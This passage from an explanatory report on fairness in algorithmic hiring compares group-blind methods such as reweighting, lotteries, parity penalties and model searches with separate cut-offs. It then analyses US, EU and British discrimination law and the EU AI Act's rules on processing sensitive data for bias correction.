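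| | Reasoning 70%, files 30% | Reasoning 30%, files 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, A and B | 38 and 22 | 32 and 28 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Qualified among them, A and B | 25 and 14 | 22 and 17 |
| TPR, A and B | 69% and 48% | 61% and 59% |
| Qualified people selected | 39 | 39 |

The new weights raise the ratio and group B's TPR, and the company finds just as many qualified people. This works because the files exercise predicts performance as well as the reasoning test does and has a smaller gap between the groups. If 60% of the people who did well only on reasoning were qualified, instead of 50%, the company would find three fewer qualified people with the new weights than with the old ones.

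Real tests can be weighted in many ways, usually with some trade-off between the quality of hires and adverse impact. *Combining Predictors to Achieve Optimal Trade-Offs Between Selection Quality and Adverse Impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007) gives a procedure for finding the Pareto-optimal weightings, where neither quality nor adverse impact can be improved without worsening the other. The employer then chooses among these.

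Potosky, Bobko and Roth, in *Some comments on pareto thinking, test validity, and adverse impact*, objected that employers who use the procedure give up some validity for an uncertain reduction in adverse impact. The objection is reasonable when an employer calculates the weights from a small sample, because the weights then partly reflect chance. In a later study, De Corte, Lievens and Sackett themselves found that fixed weights may do as well as Pareto-optimal ones even in applicant pools as large as 500, so many employers may not need the calculation.

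### Drawing lots among close scores

Random draws among close scores, described earlier for the last of five places, are also group-blind. With the same ten applicants, and their scores read as probabilities of being qualified, the employer could hold one draw for all five places among everybody above some score:

| Who enters the draw | Expected selection rates, A and B | Ratio of these rates | Expected qualified people |
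|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the five highest scorers | 67% and 25% | 0.38 | 4.44 |
| The seven who scored 0.79 or more | 60% and 36% | 0.60 | 4.31 |
| The nine who scored 0.70 or more | 56% and 42% | 0.75 | 4.15 |
| All ten | 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 4.05 |

Everyone in the draw has the same chance of being hired, so the disparate impact ratio depends only on how many people from each group enter the draw. In this pool the draw reaches parity only when it includes everyone, and the scores then have no effect on who is hired. A narrow band still moves the ratio slightly closer to parity.

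### Penalising the gap during training

A developer can also build the parity aim into the training itself. To the usual measure of prediction error, Zehlike and colleagues add a second term:

Total to minimise = ranking error + γ × (average exposure of A − average exposure of B)²

Exposure here is a candidate's estimated chance of coming first in the ranking. The second term applies only when group B has less exposure. The developer chooses the value of γ. When it is zero, the model trains as usual, and a higher value lets the model depart further from the training data to close the gap. A developer who wanted TPR parity could compare the exposure of only the qualified people in each group.

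The developer has to leave group membership out of the model's inputs for the result to be group-blind. The algorithm can then reduce the penalty only by changing how much the other inputs count, and some of those inputs will help predict group membership.

### The long-haired applicants

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested this approach on a company's simulated hiring records for 2,000 people, half of them women. The company had hired purely on work experience, and it had hired far more men because they averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5. The records also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring but was greater on average among women.

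They then trained a model under a parity constraint, without giving it anyone's sex. Women's selection rate was about 105% of men's, but the model achieved this by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the company would have hired before, and accepted long-haired men with too little experience.

Employers are unlikely to use hair length in a hiring model, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The constrained model changed 43 students from "admit" to "reject", including five women whose other details, such as country and field of interest, resembled those of the men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*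 (2020) argues that a model can reach parity by favouring fields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over fields like machine learning. This penalises the women who chose machine learning and gives other women a reason to avoid it.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that openly using a separate cut-off for each group does at least as well. A group-blind rule that selects the same share of each group either picks the same people as separate cut-offs would or picks someone less likely to be qualified. In the ten-applicant example, separate cut-offs give equal selection rates and 4.39 expected qualified people. The draw also equalizes the rates, but it loses almost eight times as many expected qualified people.

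The difference can be large in practice. When the task was to predict high incomes from census records, the constrained model left the ratio of women's selection rate to men's unchanged at about 0.3, while separate cut-offs raised it to 0.53 at the same accuracy. The proof covers selection rates, not TPR parity, although, as explained earlier, separate cut-offs also equalise TPRs with the least loss of accuracy.

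The hair-length result is a strong argument against applying a parity constraint to inputs that nobody has checked. It is a much weaker argument against reweighting two tests that both measure the work, because an applicant who does badly on the files exercise loses points for something that matters to the job, whatever group she belongs to.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Lipton and colleagues compare group-blind methods with separate cut-offs for each group, which an American employer mostly cannot use. A more practical comparison is with the other models the employer could have built. Equally accurate models can choose different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Because training involves chance, a developer can train many models, discard the inaccurate ones and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups. Researchers who study disparate impact call such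 a model a less discriminatory algorithm.

The developer uses group data only in the final choice of model. The search might still select a model that happens to favor long hair, but nothing in the training encourages this.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained three common types of model thousands of times on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points across the retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. The largest loss of accuracy they saw from choosing the model with the smallest gap was about 5 points, for one type of model on the mortgage data.

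The search was also cheap, at an estimated computing cost of $0.00004 per model. After about 60 models, each further one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and sometimes fewer than ten models were enough. The paper's main contribution is a stopping rule: keep training until the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than its cost. An employer who follows the rule has a record to show a court that more searching would hardly have helped. The rule works for other measures too, so an employer could search for the smallest TPR gap instead.

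These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The training sets were samples of only 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less. The 20-point difference is also between extremes, and a model that looks best on one set of data does so partly by chance.

To allow for luck, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, chose the best of 100 models on one set of data and measured it on another. The gains were smaller. On the census income records, the chosen decision tree's gap in selection rates was 4.5 points smaller than the average of the 100 models. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the gap shrank by 1 point or less, and the models also became slightly more useful. On a small set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant reduction.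 Retraining alone would probably not get an employer with the 18-point gap of the 1,000-applicant example to four-fifths.

Laufer and colleagues also asked whether a firm can claim that no fairer model could exist. They measure usefulness as TPR minus the false positive rate, when both kinds of error matter equally. A rule with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists whenever the firm's model scores no higher than:

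1 − (the smaller of A ÷ Q and B ÷ U) × difference in base rates

A and B are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and Q and U are the total numbers of qualified and unqualified people. For the 1,000 applicants, the threshold is 1 − (500 ÷ 700) × 0.2, or 0.86. The employer's unadjusted list scores only 0.38 − 0.05, or 0.33. So a trade-off is not mathematically inevitable, but the proof allows a rule based on who is actually qualified, which no employer has. Finding the least discriminatory model is also computationally hard in general, though Laufer and colleagues show that a firm with full information could efficiently find one very close to it.

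In court, rejected applicants have an advantage because they can see who actually applied. With enough flexibility, they can almost always construct a model that looks better on that data. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose asking whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to do better on future applicants. They also warn against punishing a firm for rejecting a model that later turned out to be fairer. When they trained 100 random forests with different random starting points, the one they chose was truly the fairest only about 30% of the time.

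The model with the smallest gap across all of a vendor's customers might still have a large gap for a particular job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of the vendor pymetrics, argues for analysing each position separately because one vendor's recommendations affect many employers.

When an employer chooses among 60 near-identical models by the gap between groups, an applicant may lose an interview because of which model the employer kept. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes this worry about arbitrary predictions alongside the hope of more fairness with little loss of accuracy. An employer that trains one model and uses it without looking at the result also lets chance decide who loses an interview.

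### Is a neutral rule with a parity aim lawful?

The legal case for these methods begins with the fact that, under a group-blind formula, a rejected applicant from group A can't show that he would have passed if he had belonged to group B, as he could under separate cut-offs. When the insurance company swaps its weights, 30 people who did well only on the reasoning test lose their interviews, and 12 of them are from group B.

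Kim finds support in the Supreme Court's constitutional cases. To keep its state university racially diverse, Texas passed a law admitting students in the top tenth of each high school class, and the Court appeared to have no objection to it in *Fisher v. University of Texas*. In *Parents Involved* (2007), Justice Kennedy wrote that school boards may choose sites for new schools and draw attendance zones with race in mind. Even Justice Scalia, a firm opponent of racial preferences, accepted that a state could favour small or new businesses to undo past discrimination. None of these cases concerned Title VII, but they support distinguishing an aim that takes account of race from a rule that sorts people by race.

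Under Title VII, an employer can be liable for refusing an alternative with less disparate impact, so adopting one can hardly be unlawful in itself. This may be the best argument that adopting such an alternative is lawful.

Leaving group out of the formula is not a complete defence. Kim notes that a developer who used racial data to find stand-ins for race, and then used them to exclude a group, would plainly break the law. Lipton and colleagues apply similar reasoning to developers with good intentions. If the other inputs reveal group completely, a powerful model trained for parity can reproduce separate cut-offs without receiving group as an input, and they see no reason to judge this more leniently than using separate cut-offs openly. Kim distinguishes between removing an input because it is unreliable, which she considers lawful, and letting software remove inputs until the gap disappears,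 which she considers legally uncertain. On exams, *Hayden* allowed a redesign, but an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling forbade new weights.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite view. Its opinion treats a race-neutral change made to alter racial balance as intentional discrimination against the members of the group "who are balanced down". On this view, if groups A and B were races and the company swapped its weights to raise the ratio, it discriminated against everyone in group A who lost an interview. The opinion relies on the principle that the government may not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids it to do directly. Disguising a preference as a weighting would be an obvious way to do it indirectly.

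The legal support for this is weaker than the opinion's wording suggests. The opinion cites *Callais*, where the Supreme Court was discussing decisions by government actors, which do not include a private employer choosing between two models. It also cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, and a dissent is not law. But Title VII does bind private employers, and a court that accepted the Office's reasoning about purpose could apply it to Title VII. The pending Montgomery County case may show how much of this reasoning the present Court accepts.

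The Office's position is also hard to reconcile with its own account of step three, where it treats an employer's refusal of an equally effective alternative with less impact as grounds for a strong inference of discrimination. An employer with two equally good models would then invite suspicion by keeping the one with the larger gap. If it switched to the other in order to change the balance, it would break the law unless it met the *Ricci* standard.

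The employer's records will therefore matter a lot. If a log shows that the employer trained 60 models and kept the one with the smallest racial gap, it is good evidence that the employer searched for a less discriminatory alternative, but also evidence that it acted with a racial purpose. Replacing a biased rating or an irrelevant input is easier to defend, because the employer can give a reason that would hold even if the change had not affected the groups' selection rates.

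## European Union and British law

European employers face two prohibitions much like the American ones. Unlike American law, European law has no specific ban on altering test results by race or sex, and it sometimes lets an employer prefer a member of an under-represented group. Britain based its rules on the EU's and kept them after leaving.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait such as race, sex, religion, age, disability or sexual orientation. It corresponds to disparate treatment, but the claimant does not have to prove intent. In the ten-candidate example, suppose group A is men and group B is women. If the employer replaces A.84 with B.79, it has treated A.84 less favourably because he is a man. A good aim is generally no defence. The exceptions are narrow, and the relevant one is positive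 action, the European term for affirmative action.

Indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, give the example of a minimum height requirement, which excludes more women than men. Once the claimant has shown the disadvantage, the employer must disprove it or justify the practice as a necessary and proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Under official British guidance, which Wachter and colleagues quote, saving money is not enough to justify a practice, and there must be no workable alternative with a less discriminatory effect.

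In Europe, an employer defending its hiring model has to show that there was no less discriminatory alternative, whereas in the United States the rejected applicant has to find one. A European employer that could have used a second model that had a smaller gap between groups and selected 113 qualified people instead of 114 would have to explain why it did not.

### No fixed threshold

Neither the EU nor Britain has a four-fifths rule. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) that fairness in EU law depends on context. Courts may consider how badly the practice harms each person, how many people it affects and how large the gap is. They add that a court can find discrimination even where a system satisfies some measure of fairness.

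A ratio alone did not settle a dispute over a British rule that let workers claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, thought this gap did not look large enough to suggest sex discrimination, but said a smaller gap might do so if it persisted. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had persisted and was enough, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

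*Essop v Home Office* (2017) is closer to ranking software. Civil servants seeking promotion had to pass a skills test, and ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate. Nobody could explain the gap, and the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to, though an employer may still show that a particular person failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing. A rejected applicant therefore does not have to identify which of a model's hundreds of features lowered her group's scores.

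As in the United States, equal true positive rates would not block such a claim. They could help at the justification stage if the employer can defend its label.

### Positive action in the Court of Justice

EU directives let member states permit positive action, so an employer also has to check national law. The main limits come from legal disputes over preferences for women in public jobs.

The German state of Bremen gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts. Eckhard Kalanke lost a promotion in the parks department as a result. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court rejected the rule because the priority was automatic. North Rhine-Westphalia had nearly the same rule, but a man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. The Court accepted this version in *Marschall* (1997), provided that every candidate received an objective assessment covering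 individual circumstances.

*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a Swedish professorship. Swedish rules required the university to choose a sufficiently qualified woman over a better qualified man unless the difference was so great that the choice would no longer be objective. The university appointed a woman over a man whom its selection board had rated considerably stronger. The Court held that EU law did not allow such a preference, even for a limited number of posts, but did allow one between candidates of equal or nearly equal merit, again with an individual assessment.

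A quota that equalises selection rates for the job itself would probably fail on both grounds, because it gives priority automatically, based on a count of each group, and may favour a less qualified candidate over a more qualified one. Müller (2023) points out in *Fairness in Machine Learning as 'Algorithmic Positive Action'* that the Court expects a preference to take some account of qualifications, which pure selection-rate parity does not.

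Group cut-offs for TPR parity take account of qualifications only for each group as a whole. With cut-offs of 0.83 for men and 0.81 for women, a man who scores 0.82 fails and a woman who scores 0.81 passes. The Court, however, compares the two people competing for the post. The cut-offs work much like the Swedish rule, because anyone who reaches their group's cut-off counts as good enough, so a woman can be chosen over a better qualified man.

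A tie-break is much easier to defend. If a man and a woman both score 0.84 and women are under-represented in the job, the software can flag the tie and a manager can prefer the woman after considering any reason to choose the man. The Hesse rules that the Court approved in *Badeck* (2000) allowed reasons such as serious disability and long-term unemployment to outweigh the preference. Software that always placed the woman first would have the same flaw as Bremen's rule. Müller concludes that employers may have to leave the final decision to a human. Since the Court accepts preferences between candidates of nearly equal merit, an employer might also treat close scores as ties, if it bases the range that counts as a tie on the measured error in the scores.

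### Quotas for interviews

The Court is more lenient about selection for interview, where employers do most of their re-ranking. Where women were under-represented, Hesse required public employers to interview at least as many women as men, or every female applicant, as long as the women met all the requirements of the post. In *Badeck* the Court accepted this because an interview offers only a chance at the job.

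By that reasoning, DetGreedy could give women two of the five interviews if B.79 meets the job's requirements and women are under-represented in the job. An American employer that did the same would probably break the law. But *Badeck* concerned sex, public employers and a rule based on state legislation, so a private employer that re-ranked by ethnicity would be relying on an extension of the ruling.

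The employer could reduce its risk by adding an interview for B.79 instead of giving her A.84's place. It would then interview four of the six men and two of the four women, a ratio of 0.75. A.80, who outscored B.79 by 0.01, could still complain, but he would have lost only a place that the employer had not originally planned to offer.

A strict hiring quota needs firmer legal support. Wachter and colleagues cite an equal split between Catholic and Protestant police recruits in Northern Ireland as lawful positive action, but that policy had its own statute and a specific exception in an EU directive.

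### Section 159 of the Equality Act

In England, Wales and Scotland, section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer favour a candidate in recruitment because of a protected characteristic, but only under these conditions:

- The employer reasonably thinks that people with the characteristic suffer a connected disadvantage, or that their participation is disproportionately low.
- The favoured candidate is "as qualified as" the other.
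- The employer has no policy of favouring people with the characteristic.
- Favouring the candidate is a proportionate way to reduce the disadvantage or raise participation.

The third condition rules out a standing quota. DetGreedy applies the same preference to every vacancy, which is a policy even if it exists only in code. Group cut-offs for TPR parity fail for the same reason, and they also fail the second condition whenever a lower scorer is chosen over a higher scorer. Section 159 defines recruitment as the process of deciding whether to offer someone a job, which seems to include shortlisting. A British employer therefore probably can't rely on the reasoning in *Badeck* to justify a quota for interviews.

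A tie-break can satisfy section 159 if a manager decides each case and the candidates really are equally qualified. Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally qualified, then favoured those from under-represented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man who had done well at the interview, sued. In 2019 an employment tribunal upheld his claim, finding that the candidates were not equally qualified and that the force's approach was disproportionate. An employer that treated everyone scoring above 0.70 as equally qualified would be making the same argument as Cheshire Police. Treating scores from 0.82 to 0.84 as tied would be easier to defend, if the employer could show that such small differences do not predict performance.

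Disability is an exception. The Equality Act does not treat favouring disabled people as discrimination against people without a disability, so a British employer may move disabled applicants up a ranking.

### Do measures based on past labels preserve bias?

Wachter and colleagues argue that the choice of fairness measure can itself create a legal problem. They call a measure "bias preserving" if software that reproduced its labels perfectly would always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" otherwise. Of the 20 measures in a 2018 review, 13 are bias preserving, including TPR parity, equalized odds and calibration. Selection-rate parity is bias transforming. Miconi also asked whether a perfect predictor would satisfy a measure, but counted this in the measure's favour, whereas Wachter and colleagues treat it as a warning.

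Their argument runs as follows:

1. EU discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means correcting for the effects of past disadvantage, as well as at equal treatment from now on.
2. Labels such as past hiring decisions record past inequality.
3. A measure that compares error rates against those labels treats the inequality as a neutral starting point.
4. Where people already know of an unjustified disparity, using such a measure to make decisions can therefore give a claimant initial evidence of discrimination, which the employer then has to justify.

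As an example of the danger, they describe the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school-leaving exams. It fitted each school's grades to its past results, so strong pupils at schools with weak records received lower grades than they deserved.

Wachter and colleagues do not claim that TPR parity is illegal. They recommend it for testing software, and consider it sufficient for decisions when the labels are certain or the disparity already has a legal justification. Nor do they think that selection-rate parity settles every legal question. What they most recommend is a conditional version, which compares selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose the claims-handler applicants differ in experience:

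| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with three or more years' experience | 80 | 40 |
| Shortlisted from these | 28 (35%) | 14 (35%) |
| Applicants with less experience | 20 | 60 |
| Shortlisted from these | 2 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Shortlisted overall | 30% | 20% |

Candidates with the same experience have equal chances whichever group they belong to, so experience accounts for the whole gap between the groups. The employer then has to justify giving experience so much weight.

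### Objections to the classification

Equalized odds is also a conditional comparison, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, with the label as the condition. The claims-handler shortlist satisfies equalized odds, which they call bias preserving, and also passes a test they call bias transforming. Experience can reflect past discrimination just as a performance rating can. Wachter and colleagues answer that an explicitly chosen condition is open to public debate. That is an advantage, but an employer can also publish and defend its label.

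The word "preserving" also describes perfect software more accurately than the software employers use. In the example with 1,000 applicants, adjusting to TPR parity raised the disparate impact ratio from 0.25 to 0.58. The adjustment left the gap in the recorded base rates in place but removed a large gap that the software had added.

The fourth step of the argument is the weakest in law. A claimant challenges a ranking's effect on her group, whichever measure the developer chose, and the unadjusted ranking would be harder to justify than the adjusted one. Choosing TPR parity would hurt the employer mainly if its records showed that it knew the labels were unreliable and used them anyway.

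Equal selection rates can also harm the people they are meant to help. Wachter and colleagues warn that forcing lenders to approve loans at equal rates across groups could result in loans to people who cannot repay them. The equivalent in hiring would be recruiting people who lack the training for a job and then dismissing them.

The classification also leaves open how an employer could lawfully reach equal selection rates. Müller argues that group measures closely resemble quotas, so an employer that adjusts scores to satisfy such a measure may itself be liable for discrimination. Wachter and colleagues think EU law allows more, and that it can justify some loss to historically dominant groups if the loss is proportionate. Their examples suggest that it would be safer to change the criteria for everyone, for instance by relying less on recommendation letters. An employer that did this would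 still need to justify the new criteria, but it would not have to rank anyone by sex or race.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. The provider, usually the developer, must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The provider must also monitor the system once it is in use. The Act does not set a minimum ratio or specify whether to compare selection rates or TPRs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that it covers foreign providers and users whose system's output is used in the EU, so it can apply to an American company that ranks applicants for a job in Dublin.

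These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

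The same regulation deleted Article 10(5), which had allowed providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, to correct bias. Its replacement, Article 4a, has been in force since 27 July 2026, well before the duties begin. Processing must be strictly necessary, and the user must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Nobody else may access the data, and the user must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

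Article 4a also extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use the software. Before the change, He and colleagues had concluded that the old article did not cover monitoring a system in use. An employer now has a much better argument that it may check its own rankings for ethnic gaps, though Article 4a does not oblige it to. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this sense, so an employer does not need this permission to check for a gap between men and women, although the ordinary data protection rules still apply.

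### Does permission to use the data allow an employer to adjust scores?

The best argument that Article 4a permits adjusting rankings is that it allows processing for "bias detection and correction". Moving people up a biased ranking is one way to correct it, and the word "correction" would add nothing if the law permitted only measurement.

But an employer can also correct bias with group-blind methods, such as replacing a faulty label. The regulation's recitals describe the permission as a legal basis for processing data. It removes an obstacle in data protection law but does not create an exception to the ban on direct discrimination. An employer that re-ranks by ethnicity therefore needs permission to use the data and separate permission, under the rules on positive action, to prefer one applicant to another.

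The deletion rule is also hard to reconcile with re-ranking. Re-ranking needs every new applicant's group, so the correction never ends, whereas a developer who retrains a model needs the data only until the new model is ready. The condition of strict necessity also counts against re-ranking, because an employer would have to explain why a group-blind correction would not have been enough.

British data protection law is more explicit. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, but this permission does not cover decisions about a particular person. A British employer can therefore rely on it to calculate the disparate impact ratio or the TPR gap, but not to decide whether B.79 gets an interview.
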